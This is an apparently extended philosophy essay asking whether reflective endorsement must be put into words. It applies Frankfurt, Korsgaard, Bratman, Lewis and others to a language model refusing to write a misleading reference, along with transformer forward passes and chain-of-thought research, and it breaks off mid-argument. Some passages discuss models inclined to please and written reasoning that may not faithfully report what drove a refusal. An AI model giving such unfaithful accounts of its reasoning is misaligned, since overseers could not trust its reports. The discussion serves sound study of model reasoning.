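# Must Reflection Be Put into Words? Reflective Endorsement and Silent Reasoning in Neural Networks

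## Reflective endorsement and where a language model computes

Reflective endorsement is the act of approving of one of one's own desires or values after examining it. Some theories in moral philosophy use it as the test of what an agent really values. Suppose someone envies a colleague's promotion but, after thinking about it, rejects the envy. On these theories, the envy is not among her real values, even though she feels it. Korsgaard (1996) named the method in *The Sources of Normativity*, drawing on Frankfurt (1971), who described desires about other desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*.

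Philosophers built these theories around human beings, who often reflect by talking to themselves, so it seldom mattered whether the talking was essential. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the question harder to avoid. They can write several paragraphs of reasoning before answering, or answer at once after computing entirely in arrays of numbers. If reflection has to be in words, only the written reasoning could count as reflection. Otherwise, some of the silent computing might count too, and someone who studies only the written reasoning might be looking in the wrong place for the model's values.

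### The reference letter

A manager asks a model to write a glowing reference for a worker. The worker's file, which the manager has pasted into the request, records three safety violations. The model is inclined to please. In plainer terms, its training has left it with internal states that make agreeable replies more likely, and this request activates them. It declines anyway. The refusal could come about in any of these ways:

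- Version A: the model first writes out its misgivings. It notes the three violations, adds that a glowing letter would mislead the next employer, and then remarks that its pull toward agreeing comes from the manager's evident wish for a yes, which is a poor reason to write the letter. Then it refuses.
- Version B: the model refuses with the first thing it writes, the word "No".
- Version C: the model runs some of its internal machinery several extra times, writes nothing while it does so, and then produces "No".

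Most people would probably say that the model reflected in A and not in B, and be unsure about C. They may be right, but this ranking follows how much an onlooker can see, which doesn't settle whether an appraisal took place.

Version B uses "No" because the computation that settles whether the model refuses must then happen before the first word is written. Many refusals open with "I", which the model could still follow with "would be happy to help".

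### Endorsing a value, having it, acting on it, reporting it

Byrd (2021), in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, a review of the philosophy and psychology of reflection, describes reflective endorsement as assent given after a person has held back a first response and evaluated it. In his example, a donor thinks of an amount that feels right, asks whether it is enough and whether she can afford it, and then keeps or changes it. Reflective endorsement therefore doesn't require a change of mind. If a model examined its wish to please and then wrote the letter for a worker with a clean file, it would have reflected just as much as a model that refused.

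Byrd's account also says that the reconsidering is conscious. The definition at the start of this section leaves that out because nobody knows whether any language model is conscious, and a definition that required consciousness would settle all three versions before anyone looked at what the network does.

In the example, the model appraises its inclination to please and decides against it. Strictly, this is reflective rejection. If the model endorses anything, it endorses the competing concern for the next employer. Both rejection and endorsement require a higher-order attitude, which is an attitude about another of one's own attitudes, such as wanting not to act on a wish to please.

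Much of the writing in version A lacks that structure. The violations and the next employer are facts about the worker and the letter. A model could weigh them with great care and so deliberate, in the sense of weighing considerations to settle what to do, without its own inclination ever coming up. Frankfurt allowed for creatures like this, who reason well about how to get what they want and never ask whether their desires are desirable. Only the remark about the pull toward agreeing takes the inclination itself as its subject. Delete that remark and version A still contains deliberation in clear English, but it is debatable whether it contains any reflective endorsement. (Korsgaard's test, whether an impulse is really a reason to act, might be generous enough to count the rest of the text as an answer.)

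Endorsement also differs from three things that usually travel with it in people.

A model can have a value even when nothing calls for acting on it. For example, it may have a standing disposition against misleading employers on a day when nobody asks it for a reference. It can also have an attitude without knowing about it. On Frankfurt's account, a person can want something while unaware of wanting it, or while sincerely believing that they don't want it.

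Acting on a value is different from endorsing it. The refusal might come from a trained association between the phrase "safety violation" and refusing that outweighs the association between a polite request and complying. One disposition then overrides the other without the model appraising either. A model could also, in principle, disown its wish to please and still write the letter, just as Korsgaard grants that people do not always do what they have concluded, on reflection, that they should.

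A model can also report its values. Suppose the manager asks the next day what the model cares about, and it replies that it values honesty in references. The model learned from text that includes assistants talking this way, so it could give this reply whether or not such a value guided the refusal. A report is evidence about a model's values, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the model came to produce the report.

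The refusal is the same in versions A, B and C, so the versions must differ in what the network computed beforehand and where it computed it.

### From a request to a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Suppose a transformer with 32 layers is given the manager's request, which is 600 tokens long including the file, and has to produce the next token.

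1. The network swaps each of the 600 tokens for a long list of numbers.
2. The lists pass through the layers in order. Each layer takes in the list at every position and puts out an updated one. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.
3. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions. For each position it computes a weight for every earlier one and mixes in their contents accordingly. This is how the hidden state at the end of the request can come to carry the information that the file, several hundred tokens back, records violations.
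4. After layer 32, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one.

A forward pass is one such run, from input to the prediction of one token. The program continues the text by adding the new token and running the network again.

All 600 positions go through layer 1 together, then layer 2, and so on. A longer file therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state in *Ceiling of a Task* that within one forward pass, information travels at most as many steps as there are layers. In version B, whatever led to "No" happened within a single forward pass through the 32 layers.

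A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer, like the misgivings in version A. The model produces these tokens in the same way as any others, and each one becomes input for the next forward pass. If the misgivings take 80 tokens, the model runs 80 forward passes in sequence before the pass that produces "No", and each pass can build on the tokens already written.

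### How a result gets back to the first layer

It is tempting to picture a model that forgets everything between one token and the next except the words on the page. That picture is wrong, and the correct one needs a little notation. Write h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, with h(i, 0) for the list of numbers that enters the first layer, and let L be the number of layers. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, identify two routes by which information moves from one position to another:

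- attention: h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ + 1), where position j comes after position i;
- the written token: h(i, L) → probabilities for the next token → the token picked → h(i + 1, 0).

Attention carries information forward through the text and upward through the layers. When the model produces "No" at the end of its misgivings in version A, its layers can draw on the hidden states from every earlier position, including the results of silent computing that were never written in the text.

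In an ordinary transformer, a result computed in a late layer can re-enter the first layer only through a written token. Suppose that, at the end of the request, a 32-layer network has computed by layer 30 that its tendency to agree comes only from the manager's wish for a yes. Later positions can read that result in layer 31 and use it there and in layer 32. Layers 1 to 30 cannot use it at any later position unless the token the model writes somehow carries it. No layer can read the state after layer 32, so that state can affect later positions only through the token.

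Tirosh and colleagues point out that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. By comparison, a hidden state of 2,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 32,000 bits, though the usable information in it must be a good deal less. The 17-bit figure can also understate how much tokens convey. Eighty tokens carry up to eighty times as much, and a single well-chosen word, such as "mislead", can cause the lower layers to recompute much of what the upper layers had found before.

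A layer in a standard transformer can use only results from lower layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposed a network without this restriction, in which any layer could use past results from any other layer. There is decent evidence that the restriction causes errors. Tirosh and colleagues cite earlier work on questions that need one fact to look up another, where the network sometimes retrieved the first fact in too late a layer to use it. Copying the hidden state from that layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures.

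Their own experiment is cleaner, but less like writing a reference letter. The network receives a starting order for five objects and a list of shuffles, and must give the final order in a single token. An ordinary two-layer transformer could handle up to six shuffles but was guessing at twelve, even after eight times the standard amount of training. A network of the same depth that fed its output probabilities back in at the next position, with the same number of training steps, solved every length it had trained on, up to sixteen shuffles.

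Written reasoning gets around the restriction by using the token route repeatedly, and models depend on it for hard problems. In a study by He and colleagues, openly available reasoning models answered two sets of mathematics problems after their chains of thought were erased, and their accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did.

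For version A, though, the most useful feature of their analysis is that the proofs hold whether or not the chain accurately describes the model's reasoning, and whether or not a person could read it. Written misgivings can therefore relay results back to the first layer without accurately stating why the model refused. The relay is real computation either way, but whether it is the appraisal that its sentences describe is a separate question.

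These results do not count strongly against version B either. The theorems concern tasks in which the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the input. Noticing three entries in a file, seeing what they mean for the next employer and weighing that against a pull to agree may well take few enough steps to fit into 32 layers, but it may not, and counting layers will not settle the question.

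Version C uses a looped transformer, a network that runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Each pass feeds the block's output back into its first layer, so a late result can reach an early layer without being put into words. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a suitably built looped network can match in m loops the output that an ordinary one reaches after m written steps. Whether loops do anything comparable in trained models is an empirical question. But the architecture removes the one reason, specific to ordinary transformers, for thinking that a long deliberation must pass through text.

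### Four senses of "in words"

Researchers usually divide these cases into two kinds. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning explicit when the model writes its intermediate steps as text, and implicit (often called latent) when the steps stay in its internal states. It compares explicit reasoning to explaining one's thoughts aloud and implicit reasoning to thinking silently. This division is sensible for engineering but too coarse for reflection, because "thinking silently" covers both someone who silently recites "I shouldn't do this" and a chess player who sees the right move with no words in mind. A claim that reflection must be "in words" could mean any of four things.

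On the strictest reading, the words must be written or spoken. Talking aloud when alone qualifies. So does a chain of thought that users can't see, because the model still outputs each word as a token and takes it back as input.

On a looser reading, words that the thinker only rehearses silently also count. This is inner speech, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes as a mental phenomenon tied to a natural language, such as English, and often available to introspection. Philosophers disagree about whether it is literally speech or only an image of speech. The closest equivalent in a network would be a series of hidden states that each stand for a particular word the network doesn't emit. The feedback network of Tirosh and colleagues is a less clear case. Alongside each token, it passes forward probabilities for as many as 1,024 candidate tokens,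 so this extra information consists of words in a way, but the network doesn't settle on any of them. That seems to fall short of rehearsing a sentence, which involves choosing its words.

Or the demand might be only that the thought be verbalizable, meaning that it is in a form the thinker can readily put into words, even if she never does. The encyclopedia describes two philosophers, Bermúdez and Prinz, who distinguish thought from inner speech but connect them in roughly this way, through sentences that might express a thought. This sense is awkward to test because it concerns what the thinker could go on to say. If the manager asks the model in version B for its reasons and gets three good ones, the reasons may have been there in verbalizable form when the model refused, or the model may equally have composed them on the spot. The architecture allows for either, because later tokens can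 draw by attention on the hidden states behind the "No", but the network need not use those states faithfully.

Finally, a thought may have conceptual content without being in words. In Levelt's theory of speech production, which the encyclopedia summarizes, a speaker starts with a message that has conceptual structure but is not yet linguistic, and then finds a sentence for it. Fodor's language of thought also belongs here, even though it is a kind of language, because its symbols are not those of English or any other language that people learn. Such content is easy to mistake for words because an observer has to supply a sentence, such as "the letter would mislead the next employer", to say what a network represents.

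The table sets the senses against the three versions, looking only at what happens before the refusal.

| Sense of "in words" | Version A: written misgivings | Version B: "No" at once | Version C: extra loops, then "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written or spoken | Yes | No | No |
| Silently rehearsed | Open | Open, but there is little room for it | Open |
| Verbalizable, not produced | Open for anything beyond the text | Open | Open |
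| Conceptual, no verbal form | Open | Open | Open |

On the strictest reading, only version A can qualify. On every other reading, the answer depends on facts about the hidden states that can't be inferred from the refusal or the architecture. Silent rehearsal is the least likely candidate in version B, because inner speech unfolds one word at a time and a single pass has no stage that produces words in sequence. It is more plausible in version C, where a loop could in principle step through word-like states one by one. Neither B nor C has an obvious counterpart to the introspection that normally accompanies inner speech.

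The extra loops in version C also don't by themselves show that it reflects. Byrd warns against inferring that reasoning is reflective just because it is slow. A network could spend ten loops checking the dates of the three violations against one another without ever representing its own inclination to please. It would then take longer over the letter than version B did, but it wouldn't reflect any more than version B.

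## What theories of reflective endorsement require

Philosophers who write about reflective endorsement seldom say whether it has to be in words. They say much more about what endorsement is, and we can infer a good deal from that about whether it needs words.

Endorsement could be an episode that happens at a particular time, as when someone thinks over a wish and decides to stand by it. It could be a standing state, which a person is in even when she is asleep. Or it could be a hypothetical verdict, meaning what she would approve of if she thought about it under good conditions, whether or not she ever does. Only an episode can literally consist of words, because a sleeping person isn't saying anything and a verdict that nobody has reached has no medium. If endorsement is a state or a hypothetical verdict, words can be involved only indirectly, for example because the state has to begin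 with a verbal episode.

### Frankfurt, from volitions to satisfaction

Frankfurt changed his account several times, mostly in response to a single objection.

Frankfurt's central idea in 1971 was the second-order volition. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, illustrates it with Sharon, who smokes medical marijuana and enjoys it but believes she would be a better mother if she stopped. She has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire not to have that desire. If she also wants her desire to abstain to be the one she acts on, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions are what make a creature a person, and he called a creature without them a wanton.

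A second-order volition is a standing state. If Sharon becomes addicted and keeps smoking against her will, she still has the volition while she is lighting up, and presumably also while she is thinking about something else. In the 1971 essay, Frankfurt allows that a person's will may conform to her second-order volitions without explicit forethought or a struggle for self-control, as when some people act from kindness when they want to be kind. This doesn't show that reflection can be wordless, because the remark concerns the match between the volition and the motive the person acts on, not how she formed the volition. A kind person might have needed a long talk with herself before she came to want kindness to move her.

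In 1975, Gary Watson raised the objection that drove the later changes. If a first-order desire needs backing from a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need backing from a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because it amounted to announcing that the series would go no further.

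Frankfurt answered in 1987 by comparing evaluation to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always add it up again, but she may reasonably stop once she has no doubt about the total and expects further checks to agree with it. In the same way, a person may stop evaluating a desire when she finds no conflict among her attitudes and expects to find none, and her decision to stop makes the desire fully her own.

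On this version, endorsement is an episode. Although a decision seems like something one could announce, the comparison with arithmetic gives no reason to think it must be put into words. People add up figures on paper or under their breath, and with a short sum they may just see the total. Peeters raises a different problem with decisions. He imagines a pupil who is jealous of a classmate's higher mark and decides to identify with his own wish to congratulate the classmate. The pupil may care mainly about how he looks, to others and to himself, and so endorse a flattering picture of himself. The same doubt would apply to a model that training has shaped to look honest, even if it could write an impeccable rejection of its wish to please.

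In 1992 Frankfurt turned from decisions to satisfaction. As Peeters reports, this is a state of a person's whole psychology that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". An absence doesn't need anything further to endorse it, so the series of endorsements stops. It doesn't need words either, because it isn't something anyone does.

Satisfaction is also very easy to attain. Even a stone has no inclination to alter its condition. A language model with a wish to please and no means of appraising that wish would have no inclination to change it either, but it would be odd to conclude that the model endorses flattering managers. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a criterion and conflicts with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. Frankfurt saw the danger and, in the same essay, required that the absence of restlessness come from the person's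 understanding of how things are with her, which excludes the stone. But endorsement then depends mostly on this understanding, and he doesn't say what form it has to take.

Frankfurt's plainest statement on the matter came later, in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), where he writes that higher-order responses "need not be especially thoughtful, or even entirely overt". People take responsibility for their attitudes "quite possibly on the run and without full awareness". Unlike the 1971 remark, this is about the higher-order responses themselves. He describes rejection as something like an immune response, which can start pushing an impulse away before the person knows about it. Accepting one's attitudes is usually the default, and it happens so easily that people don't notice it.

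According to these passages, reflection does not have to be written or spoken. It is also unlikely to require silent rehearsal, since someone who recites a sentence to herself would normally notice doing so.

That doesn't make it easy for a network to qualify, because Frankfurt still requires a division within the mind. The person has to look at what is going on in her and come to some resolution about it. He contrasts this with an insect dodging a hand that is trying to swat it. The insect adjusts its movements intelligently to each new threat, but it has no view of its own impulses. The model that answers the request for a reference with an immediate "No" might be like the insect. Frankfurt does call animals "mutely immersed" in their impulses, which could suggest that they lack speech, but he explains this by saying that they can't divide their consciousness, which is different from lacking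 words.

Frankfurt also thinks that endorsing a desire doesn't amount to caring about its object. Someone with an idle wish to flick away a crumb may be willing to act on it, yet not mind if the wish disappeared. Caring about something involves wanting to keep wanting it, and being disposed to renew the desire if it fades. A person's values, in the ordinary sense, are presumably things she cares about. A single appraisal, however articulate, therefore couldn't show that a model values honesty in references. One would also have to know whether the concern persists and what happens when it weakens.

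### Korsgaard and the step back from an impulse

Korsgaard's account sounds more like a conversation with oneself. In a passage from *The Sources of Normativity* quoted in Byrd's *Christine Korsgaard on Reflection and Reflective Endorsement*, she describes having a powerful impulse to believe something. Then "I back up and bring that impulse into view", she writes, and the impulse no longer dominates her. Her problem now is whether to believe it. Frankfurt similarly writes that a desire gives a person a problem and not yet a reason. For Korsgaard, the person solves the problem by asking whether the impulse really is a reason. Endorsement is an episode on her account, because the person has to ask this about particular impulses as they arise.

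Byrd illustrates the step back with a householder who believes one should always tell the truth and is hiding Jews when a Nazi officer comes to the door. He has her ask herself, in a full sentence, whether she really must tell the officer. It is hard to see how else a writer could present her reflection, so the example would read the same even if she had felt the impulse to answer truthfully, noticed it with horror and set it aside before any sentence came to her.

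The method's history also counts against a strict requirement of words. Korsgaard traces it to Hume and states his test in general terms. A faculty, meaning a mental ability that produces judgments such as beliefs or moral approvals, passes if it reaches a positive verdict when it examines itself and its own workings. In Hume's view, the understanding fails because the more people reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less conviction they have left. The moral sense passes because it approves when it considers its own origin in sympathy.

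For Hume, this approval is a feeling, and "Morality comes from a noble source" would only be a report of it. But Hume needed most of a long book to trace moral approval to sympathy, and nobody's moral sense could have responded to that finding without language. A person can therefore reach a wordless verdict on something they could only have learned through words. A model might likewise need its written misgivings to bring the facts together and still reach its verdict on them silently.

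Two parts of Korsgaard's view come closer to requiring language. One is practical identity, which she defines as "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a nurse or someone's friend. She thinks these identities give people their reasons. Descriptions are usually made of words, but a person can see herself as a mother, and find some acts unthinkable because of it, even on days when she never puts this into words. Practical identity therefore seems to require concepts but not sentences.

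The other is Korsgaard's claim, in the last of her lectures, that reasons are public. She models the argument on Wittgenstein's case against a private language. If only one person could grasp what a word meant, there would be no difference between using it correctly and only seeming to. Similarly, Korsgaard argues, a consideration that could have force for only one person would not be a reason. She points out that people can hardly hear words in a language they know as mere noise, and that if someone calls your name, you already have some reason to stop.

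Many philosophers doubt that this argument works. If it does, it makes language more important than Frankfurt's account does, because a creature with no public language might have no reasons to reflect on. But even then, reflecting wouldn't require putting reasons into words each time. A reason is shareable only if someone can put it in a form that others can take up, which is close to requiring that it be verbalizable. A network trained on human writing might also meet the condition because it acquired whatever reasons it has from a public language, even if it produces no words when it uses them.

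Korsgaard's requirements beyond the medium of reflection may be harder to meet. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks her why the reflective self must decide anything instead of passively observing the unreflective one, and why it must decide on the basis of reasons, which imply some generality. If researchers found hidden states that track how strongly a model is inclined to please, those states might amount only to passive observation. Korsgaard requires the model to rule on the inclination, and to do so in a way that generalizes. If the model rejects its wish to please because a manager's evident hope for a yes is a poor reason to mislead employers, it should also reject that wish when a worker hopes for a yes. An experimenter could test whether it does without reading any explanation.

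Korsgaard also discusses Bernard Williams, who warns against finding reflection where none took place. Suppose a knight says that he will lose his honor unless he fights a duel. Williams thinks this judgment may simply belong to the knight's way of life, without his having concluded that the duel is morally right, and that we should not assume the level of reflection is "implicitly already there". Other people can still ask whether that way of life is a good one for human beings, but then they are the ones reflecting. We would be making the assumption Williams rejects if we inferred from a model's refusal that it must have concluded that such letters are wrong.

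### Policies and ideal conditions

Michael Bratman explains endorsement in terms of plans. In his work from around 2000, a self-governing policy is a general intention about the role of one's own desires in one's thinking. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to resentment when deciding how to treat a colleague. Bratman thinks a policy can settle where someone stands, when a passing second-order wish can't, because it lasts and coordinates her decisions over months or years. He borrows from Frankfurt the condition that the person be satisfied with the policy, by which Bratman means that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies.

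Some people announce such policies, for instance by telling friends that they never answer email when angry. Others acquire them gradually. A driver may come to discount her impatience in traffic without ever resolving to. The account does not seem to require her to formulate the policy, so long as it guides which of her desires she gives weight to in her decisions.

For a model, this suggests looking for something stable that reduces the influence of the wish to please across many requests. But a blind habit could do that too. Bratman requires the policy to be about the desire and whether to treat it as a source of reasons, and to be responsive to the agent's other plans. A driver with a policy would presumably relax it while taking an injured passenger to hospital, but a driver with only a habit might not.

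David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) gives the main hypothetical account. Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a quiet life in the country is a value, you imagine that life as fully and vividly as you can and see whether you want to want it.

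So Lewis combines a standing state, the second-order desire, with a hypothetical test. Words play little part in either. Someone who can recite an accurate description of country life may be less well acquainted with it, in his sense, than someone who silently remembers growing up on a farm. Frankfurt considered a similar refinement, in which a thing's importance depends on whether people would care about it if they were properly acquainted with it. He left open whether to adopt this refinement, but added that what a person would care about is still a question of fact.

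On a hypothetical account, a model that immediately answers "No" can have the value behind that answer without having reflected, as long as it would approve of the value under good conditions. Having the model reason at length could reveal what it would approve of, but could also change it, just as a year spent vividly imagining farm life could make somebody want to live on a farm. The hypothetical verdict isn't well defined until someone says which kinds of extra thinking count as improving the conditions and which count as changing the thinker.

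| Account | What endorsement is | Does it have to be in words? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | A standing state, the second-order volition | No, though how the volition forms is left open |
| Frankfurt in 1987 | An episode, the decision to stop evaluating | Nothing requires it |
| Frankfurt from 1992 | A standing state of satisfaction, often the default | No, and the person may not be fully aware of it |
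| Korsgaard | An episode of stepping back and testing an impulse | Not each time, but reasons may have to be verbalizable |
| Bratman | A standing state, the self-governing policy | Nothing requires it |
| Lewis | A hypothetical verdict under full imaginative acquaintance | No |

### The regress of deliberation

Words might also be necessary if nobody acts for a reason without deliberating first, and people deliberate mainly in words. The regress argument is an objection to the first claim. Suppose a woman applies for a new job because she wants more satisfying work.

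1. Assume that a person acts for a reason only if she has first deliberated about whether to act.
2. Deliberating is itself something that people do voluntarily and for reasons. The woman thinks about the job and not about dinner because the application is due on Friday.
3. By the assumption, then, she must first have deliberated about whether to deliberate.
4. That earlier deliberation was also something she did for a reason, so it needed another before it, and so on without end.
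5. Nobody can finish an endless series of deliberations, so nobody could ever act for a reason.
6. People do act for reasons, so the assumption is false.

Gilbert Ryle gave an early version of this argument in 1949 against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule can also be done intelligently or stupidly, so on this view it would need its own prior consideration. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012) apply the argument to deliberation, and add that it still holds if deliberation only has to be possible. They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary, and that ordinary deliberation depends on these processes. Their argument doesn't affect Lewis's account, which explains what values are rather than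 what it takes to act for a reason.

Hardly anyone accepts the assumption as it stands. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, knows of no philosopher who thinks that every act done for a reason follows conscious deliberation. His examples are Pete, who takes an umbrella out of habit because the sky is full of thick clouds, and Sue, who jumps into a river to save a drowning child without time to deliberate. Both act for reasons because, according to Schlosser, each takes some fact as a reason, which one can do without deliberating.

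Pete's reason is about the clouds, not his desire to stay dry, and Schlosser thinks this is typical. People seldom treat their own desires as reasons, though someone might treat an obsession as a reason to see a therapist. Taking something as a reason therefore falls short of reflective endorsement. A network that silently took the three safety violations as a reason to refuse would only be doing what Pete does.

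Korsgaard's view is a better target than the assumption in step 1. She requires that a person recognize something as a reason and be moved by that recognition, though she doesn't require deliberation before each act. She argues for this with Nagel's example of a man who has been conditioned so that, whenever he wants a drink and believes he is standing in front of a pencil sharpener, he puts a coin in it. His desire and belief cause his action, but they don't make it rational. Korsgaard argues that he would be no more rational if he had been conditioned to put coins in drinks machines instead, because he still wouldn't himself grasp how his belief and desire bear on what he does.

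Peter Railton (2004) replies that the grasp could come about in the same way. In the earlier example, a woman wants more satisfying work and believes that a new job would provide it. If these two states simply cause her to apply, Korsgaard will say that she herself has no part in it. Railton observes that a third state, her recognition that the first two give her a reason to apply, can also just happen to her, perhaps through conditioning. If recognition turns a mere happening into something she does, then this recognition needs a further recognition, and the regress returns.

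Railton's version is a problem for anyone who finds written reasoning reassuring. A skeptic who suspects that a model's refusal is a trained reflex may change her mind when she reads its misgivings, because the model seems to recognize a reason in them, but training also produced its disposition to write misgivings.

### A reply on Korsgaard's behalf

Korsgaard's later work suggests a way to stop the regress using constitutive principles, which a person must be trying to follow to count as doing an activity at all. To swim, for example, a person must be trying to propel himself through the water. Someone who tries but only flails about and gets nowhere is swimming badly. Korsgaard thinks that taking the means to one's ends is a constitutive principle of action itself. If that principle guides the woman when she recognizes a reason to apply for the job, she doesn't need to recognize any further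 reason, because she couldn't be acting at all without following it.

Korsgaard then faces a dilemma about what following the principle involves. If the woman has to recognize that applying accords with the principle, and this recognition has to move her, the regress continues. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise similarly accepts the premises of an argument but asks for a further premise saying that the conclusion follows from them, and then for another. If the woman can follow the principle without such recognition, then a person can direct her own conduct without reflective recognition, and Korsgaard loses her motive for demanding it when people act for reasons.

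Korsgaard seems to prefer the second option. She treats following a principle as something that shows in what a person sees as a reason, not as an extra premise in the person's thinking. A defender might add that reasons and principles differ enough for different rules to apply. But the worry about conditioning applies to both. The woman might have acquired a habit of seeing the right things as reasons entirely by luck, and if luck would disqualify her action, it should disqualify the habit too.

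The objection looks sound. To accept it, Korsgaard would have to give up the claim that every act done for a reason involves recognizing the reason, but she could still hold that when someone does step back and test an impulse, the result has a special authority.

Without the claim, something other than recognition must explain why people are answerable for what they do. On one proposal, a person is answerable if, on learning her reason, she would either stand by it or disown it, and if disowning it would change how she goes on to feel and act. For example, Robert keeps putting off a medical appointment. He says he is too busy, but really he is afraid of hearing that he has skin cancer. When his spouse points this out, he is indignant, then sees that it's true, decides that fear is a bad reason and makes the appointment. Frank goes through all of this and disowns his fear just as sincerely,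 but stays too frightened to go. Robert was answerable for his avoidance even before he recognized the reason behind it, but Frank isn't answerable for his, because disowning his fear has no effect on it.

Words do have a role in this proposal, because being answerable means being open to other people's demands for reasons, which are normally made and answered in sentences. (Some philosophers go further and treat saying that one stands by a value as a kind of commitment.) But this exchange can happen long after the act. Before acting, the agent must already be disposed to respond to such demands, and the response must affect the motive itself.

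### What the regress leaves open

If the regress argument works, deliberation need not come before every act, and all deliberation depends on processes that aren't themselves deliberation. It doesn't follow that reflection can be wordless.

A philosopher who holds that reflection always takes place in inner speech can accept every step of the regress argument. On her view, Sue jumps into the river for a reason but without reflecting. Later, Sue wonders whether she did it partly to impress people, and sentences about her motives come to her. All of this reflection is in words, but no regress begins, because Sue didn't deliberate about whether to have those sentences.

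Words can also generate a regress. If people had to compose each sentence of reflection in an earlier sentence, they could never start, so something other than sentences must produce the first one. Likewise, when a model writes out a misgiving, such as that its pull toward agreeing comes from the manager's wish for a yes, it has no earlier written remark to copy, so the words must come from silent computation. This shows that written reflection depends on silent processes, but not that those processes are reflection, just as handwriting depends on muscle movements that aren't text. The network might appraise its inclination before it begins the remark, which would then report the result. Or the appraisal might happen only as the network writes, with each word feeding into the next.

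The regress argument does not identify a wordless appraisal of one's own attitude, nor does it answer philosophers such as José Luis Bermúdez, who argues that thinking about one's own thoughts requires language. Someone would have to do both to show that reflection can be wordless.

### Kornblith's and Doris's doubts

All of this assumes that reflection is worth locating. Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have badly overrated it. They turn to reflection because an unexamined belief might be false and an unexamined desire might be one that the person is merely stuck with, but second-order attitudes can be wrong or alien in the same ways. If first-order states need a check, so do second-order ones. If the checking can reasonably stop at the second level, Kornblith sees no reason why it couldn't have stopped at the first. He also cites psychological evidence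 that people who examine their own thinking often become more confident without becoming more accurate.

John Doris's *Talking to Our Selves* (2015) concentrates on self-ignorance. In a much-cited example from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair furthest to the right. Asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. Doris argues that if agency depended on an accurate view of one's own motives, people would exercise it much less often than they suppose. He still thinks people have agency. In his view, they express their values in what they do, and they work those values out largely by talking with one another.

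These doubts have different implications for whether reflection must be put into words. Kornblith's argument applies to silent and verbal appraisal alike. The stocking study specifically challenges the view that putting reflection into words makes it trustworthy, because the shoppers gave fluent explanations that were false. Yet Doris's own positive view gives talk a larger role in agency than Frankfurt's does, even though the talk needn't be accurate about causes.

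*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* also criticizes the reflective picture. It argues that wholeheartedness, the ideal of a self without inner conflict, does substantial harm to how people understand their commitments. That is a fair complaint about Frankfurt's ideal, but reflective endorsement doesn't depend on the ideal, because a person can reject one of her wishes while remaining thoroughly ambivalent.

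Defenders of reflection have a decent reply to Doris. For Frankfurt, what matters is whether a person now takes responsibility for a desire, whatever its history. He never claimed that reflection reveals where the desire came from. A shopper can be wrong about why she picked the right-hand pair and still be right that she doesn't want to choose by position. But this reply works only if she is appraising a motive she actually has. If she endorses her concern for quality, but no such concern played a part in the choice, we learn little about the choice from her endorsement.

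The reply to Kornblith can begin from a point Korsgaard finds in Francis Hutcheson, a predecessor of Hume. People can judge their moral sense from the point of view of self-interest, of benevolence, or of the moral sense itself, but they can't step outside every such point of view and still ask whether something is good. The stocking study bothers people because, on reflection, they think a stocking's position is a silly reason to prefer it. Kornblith, too, asks readers to reflect and change their minds. So his criticism can't show that reflection has no authority, though it may well show that one person's private reflection on one occasion has much less authority than philosophers have claimed.

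Kornblith could accept that and still ask what the second level adds to the first. Part of the answer is that the second level can change the first, as Robert's second thoughts changed what he did about the doctor. Whether it does so in a given case is an empirical question. If a model disowned its wish to please at length but the wish kept shaping its replies as before, the model would be in Frank's position. If something in its hidden states appraised the wish and reliably weakened it, the model would be closer to Robert's position, even if it never wrote about the wish.

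## The argument that reflection needs language

None of the main theories of endorsement requires people to put their reflection into words each time, but these theories may have overlooked a limit on what a mind can do without language. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues that creatures without language can think about the world but can't think about their own thoughts. If he is right, a network could reject its wish to please only by producing, or at least rehearsing, sentences.

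Much of Bermúdez's book defends the view that some animals and infants, without language, represent the world and choose actions for their consequences. But he claims that thinking about thoughts, which he calls intentional ascent, requires thinking about words, or semantic ascent.

### From thoughts to sentences

For reflection, the argument goes like this:

1. Reflection takes one of the thinker's own thoughts or attitudes as its object.
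2. A thought can be an object of assessment only if some vehicle holds it in place while the thinker assesses it. (A vehicle is whatever carries a thought, as ink on a page carries a message.)
3. For the thinker, only sentences of a public language such as English can do this.
4. So reflection takes place in sentences, which the thinker must at least rehearse silently.

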